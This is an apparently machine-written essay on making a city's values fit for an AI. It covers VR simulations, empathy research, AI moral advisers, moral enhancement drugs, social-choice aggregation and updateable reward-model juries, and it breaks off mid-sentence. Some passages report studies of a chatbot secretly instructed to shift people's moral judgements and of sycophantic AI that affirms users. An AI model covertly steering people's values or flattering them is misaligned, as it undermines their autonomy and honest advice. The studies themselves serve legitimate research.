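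Equation 3 also doesn't correct for length. If the editor doubles the length of every scene in the first film and the feelings stay the same, the total doubles to 28. Counting duration makes sense in real life, where 90 seconds of pain is worse than 60, and it would correct the mistake Kahneman's volunteers made, but a film can be longer or shorter than the event it depicts. Dividing the total by the running time would remove the advantage of long films but not the editing problem, since the two ten-minute versions would still average +1.4 and −1.

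A short simulation might even strengthen one of the errors it is supposed to correct. People overestimate the lasting effect of many changes because they don't foresee how much they will adapt. Someone who spent ten minutes in a virtual wheelchair would experience a beginner's frustration but not the adjustment that follows over months.

Aliman and Kester describe preemptive simulations as access to a "simulated first-person experience" of future states of the world. Even if these simulations predicted feelings perfectly, a future that felt pleasant could still be morally wrong. In Aliman and Kester's own example of a secret genocide, the survivors are all flourishing and know nothing of the killings, so a simulation of being one of them would feel wonderful.

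Showing viewers the killings too, as a defender might suggest, would horrify them and lower the total, but the measure can't distinguish horror at a wrong from other kinds of discomfort. Many people would squirm at a film of a surgeon opening a child's chest to save her life, but perhaps not at one of a cheerful, well-run swindle. Aliman and Kester reasonably call the total only a potential constituent of well-being. A simulation could correct a resident's false belief about what living near a free-range farm is like, but the city couldn't judge from the pleasantness of the experience whether the farm treats hens as it should.

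### Drawings and animations

*Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of whether richer simulations change moral judgements. Participants, mostly students, viewed a series of traffic scenes with a self-driving car and rated how relevant each of ten considerations was to what the car should do, on a scale from 1 to 5. One group of 103 saw simple black-and-white drawings, and another of 101 saw 3D animations of the same scenes. The two studies took place about a year apart.

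| | Drawings | Animations |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of physical harm, low-risk scenes | 3.58 | 3.77 |
| Relevance of the pedestrian's responsibility, high-risk scenes | 3.12 | 3.55 |
| Relevance of damage to the car, low-risk scenes | 3.81 | 3.11 |
| High-risk scenes recognised as such | 83% | 81% |
| Low-risk scenes recognised as such | 60% | 50% |

Gros and colleagues interpret the changes as a shift towards minimising harm, and conclude that the animations gave people a deeper understanding of the dilemmas. But the animations also led people to give more weight to the victims' social status. That is hard to describe as concern for harm, and many people would call it a prejudice. The researchers acknowledge that a realistic scene makes features such as a person's age or gender more noticeable.

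The animations may have removed a bias. A drawing doesn't show how fast a car is going, so people who saw drawings may have underestimated the danger. Participants also judged the animated scenes relevant to a car's decisions more often than the drawn ones, 75 per cent of the time against 62.

The bottom two rows of the table suggest that the drawings had not been hiding danger, because the animations didn't help people to spot the dangerous scenes. They only made people more likely to misjudge the safe ones, apparently by making them more alarmed. Averaged over the two kinds of scene, viewers of the drawings were right about 72 per cent of the time and viewers of the animations about 66 per cent.

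This is weak evidence, because the groups consisted of different people and Gros and colleagues report no significance test for the fall from 60 to 50 per cent. The "correct" answer was also only the one that the designers intended. Perhaps a car that squeezes past a wheelchair is more dangerous than they thought, and the animation made this visible. Researchers could find out by showing both formats to people from the same pool, using scenes with known accident rates, and asking them to estimate the risk. The format that produced more accurate estimates would be the less biased one, at least about risk, but accident statistics could not show whether physical harm deserves a 3.58 or a 3.77.

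Gros and colleagues chose not to use VR because they wanted participants to judge as impartial observers, and feared that VR would make them feel like the driver or the pedestrian. Kester co-wrote both this paper and the proposal for first-person simulations, although the two favour different points of view. Whoever runs the simulation has to choose one, and a resident who sees the road from the pavement may well give different weights from one who sees it from the car.

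### Virtual reality and empathy

Aliman and Kester also hope that immersive technology will make people kinder, and researchers have much more evidence on this question. In 2015, the filmmaker Chris Milk called VR the "ultimate empathy machine". *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality* (Canet and Marin-Garcia, 2025) combined 85 studies, with 11,746 participants, of VR experiences about refugees, people with schizophrenia or other groups at risk of exclusion. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

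Emotional empathy, which means sharing or responding to someone's feelings, rose by 0.45 standard deviations after people used virtual reality. The average person who had used it would therefore feel more emotional empathy than about 67 per cent of people who had not. Cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking or feeling, rose by only 0.20 standard deviations, which chance could explain. The effect on behaviour, such as donating money, was 0.14 standard deviations.

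Martingano, Hererra and Konrath (2021), in *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy*, suggest a reason for the gap. A vivid scene can arouse feelings automatically, but understanding another person takes effort and imagination, and VR may leave the viewer little to imagine. The feelings also seem to fade. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, a review of ways to increase empathy, cites research in which emotional empathy rose immediately after VR and later returned to its starting level. Canet and Marin-Garcia used only measurements taken straight after the experience, so their averages reflect the immediate effect.

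A stricter review, *The effectiveness of digital interventions for enhancing empathy in adults* (Williams, Xie and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. It included only randomised trials, 24 in total, and covered apps, online courses and games as well as VR. The average effect on empathy was 0.19. Small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, and when the reviewers corrected for this, the effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. VR did no better than the other formats, although with so few trials the review could have missed a modest advantage. An earlier review of mostly face-to-face empathy training had found an effect of 0.63.

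Part of the disagreement may come from differing definitions of empathy. *Expanding the empirical study of virtual reality beyond empathy* mentions a review that found 43 of them in the literature.

For a society looking for its own blind spots, the differences between the groups depicted matter more than the averages. In Canet and Marin-Garcia's analysis, VR had an effect of 0.53 when it depicted refugees, migrants or victims of racism, but only 0.09 when it depicted people whom viewers might hold responsible for their troubles, such as homeless people and drug users. Only nine studies covered the latter group, but the result suggests that VR strengthens sympathy where viewers already think it is deserved and does little where they don't. VR may therefore do little in a city where most people think hens don't matter. The analysis doesn't test this, because it left out the few studies about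 animals.

More empathy doesn't guarantee better judgement either. In a 1995 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, people who had focused on one sick child's feelings were far more likely to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more. If the city's simulation followed a single hen, residents might empathise with her and vote for a policy that is worse for the other 49,999 hens.

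### Two designs for an AI adviser

An AI adviser could help people with the reasoning that VR leaves out. In 2018, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" modelled on the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts, reasons consistently and has no personal bias. A person would tell the AI their principles, and it would gather the facts and work out what those principles require.

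Suppose a resident says that she opposes causing pain for small savings. An AI adviser could read the inspection reports and warn her that the eggs in a box with a meadow on the lid come from caged hens. The warning would correct what she would consider a mistake by her own standards. If her neighbour says that hens don't matter, the adviser would apply his standards and help him find the cheapest eggs from caged hens.

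Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that such an adviser leaves its user passive. People would enter their values without examining them and leave the reasoning to the machine. Lara and Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant, which asks users for their reasons, supplies facts, and points out vague concepts and faulty logic, but leaves the conclusion to them. It might ask the neighbour whether he would accept the same cage for a dog, and if not, what the difference is.

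The Socratic design can prompt users to question values that the first design takes as given. But it isn't neutral, because somebody has to decide which questions it asks. An assistant that always asked about the hens and never about the farm workers would steer its users even if it never stated an opinion.

Giubilini and Savulescu's design has a further difficulty, which an experiment from November 2026 makes plain. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people in Britain and the United States with a questionnaire and built three AI advisers for each person. In one dilemma, a parent has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. For someone who puts family first, the advisers would argue roughly as follows:

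- One recommends family time because being present is how parents care for their children. This matches both the person's values and the decision those values seem to favour.
- Another recommends family time because it leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later, which matches only the decision.
- The last recommends the promotion because the money will help the children, which matches only the values.

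The same value can therefore support either choice. If a user enters only that they care about family, the adviser must interpret what caring requires, and that interpretation is a moral judgement the user did not supply.

For each of eight dilemmas, participants said which adviser they would rather ask. Their most common choice, made in 40 per cent of cases, was the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. This is encouraging for Lara and Deckers, since it suggests that many people like to have their conclusions challenged by an adviser that shares their values. When participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks, their preference moved towards the one that matched both their values and their decision. The share who wanted none of the three rose from 12 per cent for consultation to 38 per cent for letting an AI act on their behalf. Park and colleagues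 measured preferences, though, and people may prefer an adviser that does not improve their judgement.

### What AI advice does to judgement

Several experiments have measured how much advice influences people's moral judgements. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. Before answering, each participant read advice either for or against pushing, with or without supporting arguments. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. They analysed the answers of the 1,269 participants who could afterwards identify the advice and its source.

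| Share who thought it right to push | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with arguments | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without arguments | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with arguments | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without arguments | 78% | 19% |

The advice strongly influenced people's judgements, but the researchers detected no effect from the arguments that came with it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people are uncomfortable facing a dilemma, accept any recommendation as a way out, and then find reasons for it. The chatbot's answers date from December 2022, and its successors handle this dilemma differently. But the finding concerns how people respond to advice, and the human-sounding "moral advisor" had the same effect. If people follow a bare verdict as readily as a reasoned one, their agreement with an adviser is no evidence that it has improved their thinking.

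People also yield to an AI's arguments after they have given their own answer. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 37 per cent of participants reversed their judgement of the footbridge dilemma after reading an AI's counterarguments. In the related switch dilemma, where the choice is whether to divert the trolley towards one person, 32 per cent did. Some of them might have changed their answer without the counterarguments if they had been asked twice, as people did in the kidney experiments.

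In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to change their minds. It argued for leniency when a participant's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. The changes persisted two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that had talked with them about other things.

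Drift in the ratings could explain some of the apparent effect. Extreme ratings tend to move back towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The control ratings stayed the same on average, but this does not rule out drift, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. If they are right, the fact that a new judgement lasts does not show that it is a refinement, because these judgements lasted even though the chatbot had chosen its side based on the participant's starting rating, regardless of the merits of the case.

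Questions appear to influence people more gently than verdicts do. Li and colleagues' experiment is the nearest thing yet to a test of the Socratic assistant. Its chatbot prepared people for group discussion by asking them questions, and was instructed to stay neutral. Of those who used it, 30.1 per cent then changed their rating of a policy, compared with 23.0 per cent of those who answered similar questions in writing and 17.4 per cent of those who watched an unrelated video. Those who only wrote answers also ended up with slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video, perhaps because nobody asked them difficult follow-up questions.

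After the group discussions, however, opinions had moved by about the same total amount in all three conditions, so people did some of their reconsidering earlier with the chatbot, but no more of it overall. Li and colleagues do not treat a change of opinion as good or bad in itself. The topics were policies such as police use of facial recognition, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a moral dilemma.

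An adviser's judgement may be unsteady too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) presented four AI models with everyday conflicts from an online forum and varied how it told the story and asked the question. Surface edits made little difference, but retelling the story from another person's point of view often changed the verdict. Changes to the set-up, such as whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, had the largest effect. Two residents with the same values and problem could therefore get opposite advice.

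Commercial pressure could make matters worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people trusted an AI more and were more inclined to use it again when it affirmed their actions in a personal conflict, but they also became less willing to repair the relationship. A company that competes for users has a reason to sell an adviser that agrees with them, and a Socratic assistant that keeps finding flaws in their arguments could be hard to sell.

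### Biomedical enhancement

Savulescu has also defended a more drastic approach. Since 2008, he and the philosopher Ingmar Persson have argued that humanity needs to improve its moral motivation, by biomedical means if safe ones exist. *Unfit for the Future* (2012), their fullest statement of the case, argues that human moral feelings evolved in small groups, so people care about family and neighbours but feel little for distant strangers, future generations or large numbers. Modern technology has made this dangerous, because a few people could now kill millions with a weapon, and billions can together wreck the climate without anyone feeling responsible. Making people cleverer would only increase the number able to do great harm.

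Persson and Savulescu accept that moral education works, but think it works too slowly. They hold that altruism and the sense of justice have a partly biological basis, and infer that drugs or genetic changes could in principle strengthen both. They want research into such methods alongside education. The inference is the weak point of the argument, because a trait such as height can have a biological basis even if there is no safe and specific way to alter it.

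John Harris, a British bioethicist, made the best-known objection to moral enhancement by drugs in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He quoted Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argued that if a drug made wrongdoing impossible, doing right would no longer be a choice or a virtue. He also thinks that acting well depends mainly on reasoning about what is right, which a drug acting on the emotions bypasses. Anger and aversion are sometimes the correct response. Harris would rather rely on education and on improving people's ability to think.

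Persson and Savulescu argue that a kind person who could never bring herself to torture anyone isn't less free than a cruel one. If a drug gave the cruel person her disposition, he would be as free as she is. Thomas Douglas gives the example of someone who feels an aversion to members of another ethnic group and wishes he didn't. Removing the feeling would help him act on his own reasons. Savulescu and Persson also imagine a "God Machine" that lets people do as they like but changes their intentions whenever they are about to commit a grave wrong. They concede that the machine would take away some freedom, but think preventing murder could be worth the loss.

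Harris's objection succeeds against the God Machine, at least in showing what would be lost, but it has little force against Douglas's volunteer. But volunteers aren't the people Persson and Savulescu are most worried about. Someone planning a massacre won't ask for a drug to prevent it, so the kind of enhancement that is easiest to defend would do least about the danger that motivates their argument for enhancement.

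The evidence so far doesn't support any drug as a general moral enhancer. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, once seemed promising. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported in 2005 that men who had inhaled it trusted strangers with more money in an investment game. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 men in 2020 and found no overall effect on trust. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found in 2011 that Dutch men who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice one man to save five others if he had an Arab or German name than if he had a Dutch one. Among men who had taken a placebo, the name made no difference. A hormone that makes people kinder to their own group could make Persson and Savulescu's problem worse.

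Citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, made healthy volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person directly to save several, as in the footbridge dilemma (Crockett et al., 2010). The study was small, tested a single dose and used hypothetical cases. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* reports that compassion-focused therapy, a form of psychotherapy, eases patients' depression and helps them treat themselves more kindly, but these benefits would do little for strangers or animals.

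### The circularity problem

It isn't obvious whether citalopram made Crockett's volunteers more moral. A follower of Kant, who thinks it wrong to use a person merely as a means, would probably say it did. A utilitarian would say it made them more willing to let five people die. A society can't tell whether the drug is an enhancement until it knows which of them is right. The drug can't settle that, so the society needs moral standards to choose a technology meant to improve them.

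The milder technologies have the same circularity. Gros and colleagues found that animations made people's answers "more utilitarian", but this is a reason to use animations only if one already wants such answers. The designer of a Socratic assistant has to decide which assumptions it should question. In 2030, when the city's residents gave hens a weight of 0.2, they might have rejected a drug that increased concern for animals, on the grounds that it made people sentimental, and welcomed one that strengthened their loyalty to their own children.

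Asking residents afterwards would still be circular, because those who had taken the first drug would judge it with their new concern for animals, and those who had taken the second would judge it with their new loyalty. Each group would probably be glad of its own choice and feel sorry for the other group.

One reply is that moral views have enough in common to start from. Nearly everyone condemns cruelty for fun, so a treatment that reduced sadism would be an improvement by almost any moral standard. This agreement is real and justifies some enhancements, but it helps less with an ethical utility function, whose weights matter most when people agree that two things are good but disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

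Another reply is that people have always used worse tools to make better ones. Engineers in the nineteenth century made very flat metal plates without a flat plate to copy. They ground three plates against each other in every pairing until all of them fitted. Two plates can fit when one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can fit in every pairing only if all are flat. Perhaps a society could likewise adjust its principles, its judgements of cases and its feelings against each other until they agree. But geometry guarantees that the plates will end up flat, and nothing comparable guarantees that only the right moral view is consistent. The method would give the resident who knows all the facts about hens and consistently doesn't care no reason to change, because that resident's views already agree with each other.

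Parents face a version of this problem when they choose a school, and people don't usually conclude that education is pointless. But parents make different mistakes, so their children grow up to disagree with each other and can find some of the errors. A whole society that took the same drug or used the same adviser could lose the people who would have noticed what went wrong.

The safest option is to enhance only abilities that people can test without settling a moral question, such as estimating risks accurately, remembering evidence and spotting contradictions. Harris's preference for better reasoning supports this option. The city could compare two films using the kind of factual questions it would use to test a deliberation, and keep the film whose viewers answered more accurately. It would still have to decide which facts were worth a film, and a city that gave hens very little weight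 might never think to make one about them.

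## How many people's values are combined and built into an AI

Residents will probably go on disagreeing however well the city improves their judgement, and the school kitchens have only one AI. The city therefore needs a rule for combining thousands of sets of weights into one function, and a way to build that function into the AI.

### Aliman and Kester's formula

Aliman and Kester propose that a society begin by agreeing on how it will check the finished function, for instance by measuring satisfaction with the AI over time. It then agrees on a list of measurable things that might matter. Each person builds a personal function from the list, and the society adds the personal functions together:

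$$U_{\text{society}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[w_{n1}\,f_{n1}(C_1) + w_{n2}\,f_{n2}(C_2) + \dots + w_{nj}\,f_{nj}(C_j)\Big]$$

There are $N$ people and $j$ items on the list, $C_1$ to $C_j$. Each item is either a single measurement or a cluster of related ones. For the first item, $f_{n1}$ is the curve that person $n$ uses to turn the measurement into a score, and $w_{n1}$ is the weight they give that score. Each person's weights must sum to 1.

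Aliman and Kester compare combining people's values to an election in which everyone has one vote and can split it among the items. People don't have to agree on how much weight each item gets, only on the list of items, how the weights are added and the final check. Laws separately limit what the AI may do. Experts can also stand in for the public by estimating what the total would have been.

Suppose the city can afford only one improvement to its kitchens. Option X makes the food safer but does nothing for fairness, so it scores 1 for safety and 0 for fairness. Option Y shares good meals more fairly among the schools but does nothing for safety, so it scores 0 for safety and 1 for fairness. Ann and Ben weight safety at 0.6 and fairness at 0.4, while Carla weights them at 0.1 and 0.9.

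| | X (safety) | Y (fairness) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Carla | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **1.3** | **1.7** |

Y wins, although two of the three residents prefer X. Its total is higher because Carla prefers Y by 0.8, whereas Ann and Ben each prefer X by only 0.2. Many people would consider counting the strength of preferences an advantage over majority voting, in which two voters with weak preferences always defeat one with a strong preference.

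Ann and Ben then attend a deliberation where a doctor describes what food poisoning does to small children, and they change their weights to 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for fairness. X now wins by 1.7 to 1.3, even though each person still prefers the same option as before.

The curves $f$ are straight lines in this example, but they don't have to be. Suppose there is also a compromise, M, that scores 0.45 for both safety and fairness. With straight lines, M can never win, because the residents' average weight on at least one of safety and fairness is always 0.5 or more, which gives X or Y a higher total. But if all the residents think the first improvements matter most, they might use a square root curve. M's score then rises to about 0.67 with each resident, or 2.01 in total, which beats Y's 1.7.

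Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object to weighted sums because a high score on one value can hide a serious violation of another. Y might leave some children eating undercooked eggs and still win because of its fairness score. Bao, Huang and colleagues recommend hard limits or strict priorities for such cases, like the rule that makes Gros and colleagues' car avoid severe injuries before it considers anything else. Aliman and Kester's legal limits could serve as such a limit here if the law set a minimum standard of food safety. But residents' weights don't affect hard limits, so updating the weights can't correct a limit set in the wrong place.

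### Comparing one person's scale with another's

If Carla's scores were halved to 0.05 for X and 0.45 for Y, she would still think fairness matters nine times as much as safety, but X and Y would tie at 1.25. The outcome therefore depends on how the city scales Carla's scores relative to Ann's and Ben's.

Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. This person is comparing differences, or how much each friend would gain. Comparing levels would mean judging which friend is happier overall. Adding utilities requires only that differences be comparable. If Carla added 5 to both of her scores, the totals for X and Y would rise equally and the winner would stay the same.

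Kenneth Arrow, another economist, thought that adding different people's utilities made no sense. Harsanyi replied that people make such comparisons all the time and that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He expected people to make the most mistakes when judging those from very different backgrounds. He conceded that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much pleasure a group of enthusiasts gets from abstract art that the observer doesn't enjoy. Comparing how much moral values matter to different people may be closer to the abstract art case than to the concert ticket case. If Carla finds an unfair lunch queue intolerable and Ann barely notices it, Ann has little basis for judging how much it matters to Carla.

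The formula avoids the question by giving everyone the same total weight, which treats residents as political equals but doesn't measure how strongly they feel. Carla's gap of 0.8 shows how lopsided her weights are, not how much she cares about the kitchens. A resident who has hardly thought about the kitchens but puts all their weight on fairness has a gap of 1, while one who cares passionately about both safety and fairness may have a gap of 0.

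Equal totals can also change people's influence in ways nobody intended. Suppose the next update adds hen welfare to the list, and neither X nor Y affects the hens. Ann and Ben give hens no weight, but Carla gives them 0.5 and divides the rest in the same proportions as before, with 0.05 for safety and 0.45 for fairness. X and Y now tie, although nobody has changed their mind about either option. Carla has lost influence over the kitchens only because she cares about hens. Whoever writes the list can therefore change the outcome of unrelated decisions by adding an item.

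The equation limits the weights but not the range of each curve, so a resident whose curve runs from 0 to 10 has ten times the influence of one with the same weight whose curve runs from 0 to 1. The city would have to impose a common range to prevent this.

### Exaggeration

If Ann knows how the others will answer, she can gain by misreporting her weights. Suppose she claims to care only about safety, giving it a weight of 1, while Ben and Carla honestly report their original weights. X then wins by 1.7 to 1.3, the same score as after the deliberation. Any reported safety weight above 0.8 would be enough for X to win.

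Ben and Carla can do the same. Once all three put everything on their favourite, the totals are 2 for X and 1 for Y, and the city has in effect held a majority vote. The totals no longer reflect how strongly people prefer one option to another, and capturing that was the reason for using the formula.

This makes updates harder to interpret. Ann and Ben may have moved from 0.6 to 0.8 because of what they learned from the doctor, or because they agreed to push X through. In surveys that infer weights from choices, participants don't see how the weights are calculated, but a resident who wants hens to have a high weight can still choose free-range eggs at every price.

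Methods that use only rankings can also reward voters for misreporting their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with the Borda count, which gives each voter's favourite among four candidates 4 points, the next 3, and so on. One voter ranks them ABCD and two rank them BACD, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter pretends to like B least, B falls to 9 and A wins. When someone raised this problem with Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century, he reportedly answered that his scheme was for honest people. Medieval advocates of the method had recommended that voters first swear an oath to tell the truth.

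### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn individual rankings into a ranking for society in an acceptable way. The procedures he considered use only the order in which each person ranks the options, and not how strongly anyone prefers one to another. He proved that if there are more than two options, no procedure can meet all five of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
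- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, society does too.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become society's.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. (This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

Majority voting on each pair of options fails because it can produce a circle. If three residents rank three menus as ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

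Aliman and Kester's formula avoids Arrow's theorem by using scores as well as rankings. It can't rank options in a circle, because it gives each one a number. If the curves share a range, it works for any weights, respects unanimity and has no dictator. It breaks the independence condition as Arrow stated it, since the deliberation reversed the order of X and Y without changing how any resident ranked them. But it meets a version of the condition adapted to scores, because the order of X and Y depends only on the scores people give those two.

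However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds for numerical scores unless different people's utilities are comparable. The formula avoids this result under the assumption that equal total weights make scores comparable.

There are other ways to combine the same scores:

| Rule | Before the deliberation | After it |
|---|---|---|
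| Highest total | Y, 1.7 to 1.3 | X, 1.7 to 1.3 |
| Majority vote | X, 2 votes to 1 | X, 2 votes to 1 |
| Highest median score | X, 0.6 to 0.4 | X, 0.8 to 0.2 |
| Highest minimum score | Y, 0.4 to 0.1 | Y, 0.2 to 0.1 |

The winner changes after the deliberation only under the highest-total rule, so the choice of rule can determine whether an update has any effect.

The median has some appeal because Carla can't help Y by raising its score from 0.9 to 1. It also meets all five of Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades. But it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by a 0.6, so it still needs some kind of common scale. The minimum, which follows the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst off, depends on comparing the levels of different people's scores. If Carla added 5 to both of her scores before the deliberation, the lowest score for X would be 0.6 and the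 lowest for Y 0.4, so X would win instead.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, draw a more modest conclusion from Arrow's theorem. They would have an AI follow only the preferences on which society agrees, or very nearly agrees, and they expect larger groups to agree on less. All three residents would prefer an option that was both perfectly safe and perfectly fair, so the AI must not pick X or Y when that option is available. It would have no instructions for choosing between X and Y, and Korinek and Balwit leave such conflicts to political institutions. This rule is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't cover the trade-offs for which the city wanted weights.

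### Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow showed what can't be done with rankings, but John Harsanyi offered a positive argument for adding utilities. His theorem concerns a fixed group of people and covers gambles as well as certain outcomes. As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets it out, the theorem has three conditions:

- Each person's ranking of the gambles obeys expected utility theory.
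- Society's ranking does too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society. If it is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better for society.

If all three hold, society must rank the gambles by the sum of everyone's expected utilities, with each person's utilities on some suitable scale.

A person's choices between gambles show how strong their preferences are relative to each other. Suppose Carla is indifferent between getting the compromise M for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of Y and a 20 per cent chance of X. M must then be four-fifths of the way from X to Y on her scale, which puts it at 0.74. But no gamble of Carla's can show how long her whole scale is compared with Ann's. The theorem's phrase "some suitable scale" therefore leaves the original problem unsolved, because the theorem is compatible both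 with Carla's full scores, which make Y win, and with her halved scores, which produce a tie. Greaves accepts that the theorem supports only a weighted sum and doesn't supply the weights.

Aliman and Kester's formula has the additive form that the theorem supports, but they don't derive people's scores from choices between gambles. Carla could give M a score of 0.45 on the questionnaire even though her choices imply 0.74. The theorem would support the formula only if the city measured utilities through gambles, and weighting residents equally would still be a separate assumption.

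The conditions are open to dispute. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying expected utility theory to society. Suppose two equally deserving patients need the only available kidney. Many people think it fairer to toss a coin than to just give the kidney to one of them, but the sum of expected utilities is the same either way.

Others reject the unanimity condition because people can agree for incompatible reasons. Ann might support a new egg supplier because she believes it is safe, though unfair, while Carla supports it because she believes it is fair, though unsafe. The supplier could turn out to be neither safe nor fair, so the city has reason to settle the facts before it combines people's preferences.

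Another objection, from Sen and the economist John Weymark, is that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory gave it one, so the dispute is largely about words. The theorem also assumes a fixed population, so it doesn't help with choices about how many people will exist, which Arrhenius's theorem addresses.

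### Getting an update into the AI

An AI is easiest to update when it has an explicit utility function. If the residents' utility curves are straight lines, adding up their utilities ranks options in the same order as using their average weights. Those averages were 0.43 for safety and 0.57 for fairness before the deliberation and the reverse afterwards, so an engineer only has to swap the two numbers. The city can then rerun last year's decisions with the new weights and list the ones that would have come out differently. But the averages don't show whether the residents disagreed, since three residents who all chose 0.43 and 0.57 would have produced the same function.

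To update a language model trained on written principles, the developer has to rewrite the principles, retrain the model and test the result. The developer also has to express the numerical weights on different values in words, which loses much of their precision. For example, "Give safety somewhat more weight than fairness" could describe a weight of 0.57 or 0.65.

A developer can also replace the part of the system that judges the language model's answers and leave the model itself unchanged. Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (May 2026) describes a way to do this. Freedman worries that if updating an AI's values requires collecting a huge new set of preferences and retraining a large model, developers will put it off because of the cost, which could lead to value lock-in. Ordinary training also pools everyone's feedback into a single reward model. This in effect applies a Borda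 count, a voting rule that scores options by rank, without announcing it. Freedman wants people to be able to see and change the voting rule.

### A jury of reward models

Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment has three stages:

1. **Learning what people differ about.** Many people compare pairs of answers. A computer uses their choices to learn a small set of shared scoring functions, $V$, and a personal set of weights, $w_n$, for each person. Person $n$'s reward model is then $R_n = w_nV$. Earlier research that Freedman cites found that ten comparisons could be enough to estimate one person's weights.
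2. **Voting.** When someone asks the AI a question, a language model drafts several different answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks the drafts, and a voting rule picks the one the AI gives.
3. **Updating the jury.** When values have shifted, new participants answer a small selection of the original questions. The computer estimates only their personal weights and adds them to the pool of jurors. The language model and the shared scoring functions stay the same.

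For the kitchens, the city could recruit a few dozen residents before each update and ask each of them 20 questions.

Jurors submit rankings, so multiplying all of a juror's weights by the same number has no effect. The city would therefore not have to decide how Carla's scale compares with Ann's. Careless answers also do less damage because the overall size of a person's weights does not matter, although carelessness can still distort their proportions.

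In exchange, the system can't take into account how much more one person cares than another. A jury of Ann, Ben and Carla would choose X by two votes to one before and after the deliberation. Arrow's theorem applies again because the jury works with rankings. All four voting rules Freedman tested violate the independence condition.

### The test with simulated centuries

Nobody can collect preferences from the future, so Freedman simulated people from the past. Each person had weights for six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the typical weights by hand. In the simulated sixteenth century, three-quarters of the population were "traditionalists", whose weights averaged 1.2 for authority and −1.0 for equality. In the twenty-first, 70 per cent were "progressives", whose weights averaged −0.4 for authority and 1.2 for equality.

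The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote 78 answers to moral questions, and two fresh copies of it rated how far each answer upheld or rejected the six concerns. Each simulated person compared 20 pairs of answers. From these comparisons alone, the system estimated each person's weights well enough to rank new pairs of answers correctly 91 per cent of the time for the sixteenth century, 86 per cent for the twentieth and 90 per cent for the twenty-first.

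Juries of 30 then chose among ten answers to each of three questions, on women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman drew each type of jury 200 times and recorded the most frequent winner. When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules gave the same most frequent winner in seven cases out of nine. When the jury combined ten people from each century, the rules gave the same one in only one case out of three.

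The four rules disagreed substantially on women's rights. Under two of them, the answer that won most often with the mixed jury refused women equal rights because heaven had set man over woman. Under the other two, it was an answer that women had earned the vote through their work during the war. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices, was one of the rules that favoured the refusal. Freedman had made it the main rule because language models tend to produce many near-identical answers, and these can't split the vote under instant runoff. That is a good technical reason, but the choice of rule also affected which answer won on a moral question.

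A system that is meant to keep up with the present should not give a third of its seats to the sixteenth century. Freedman therefore proposes a sliding window, which keeps only the jurors recruited in the last $\omega$ rounds, and proves a limit on how far the jury's values can be from the population's:

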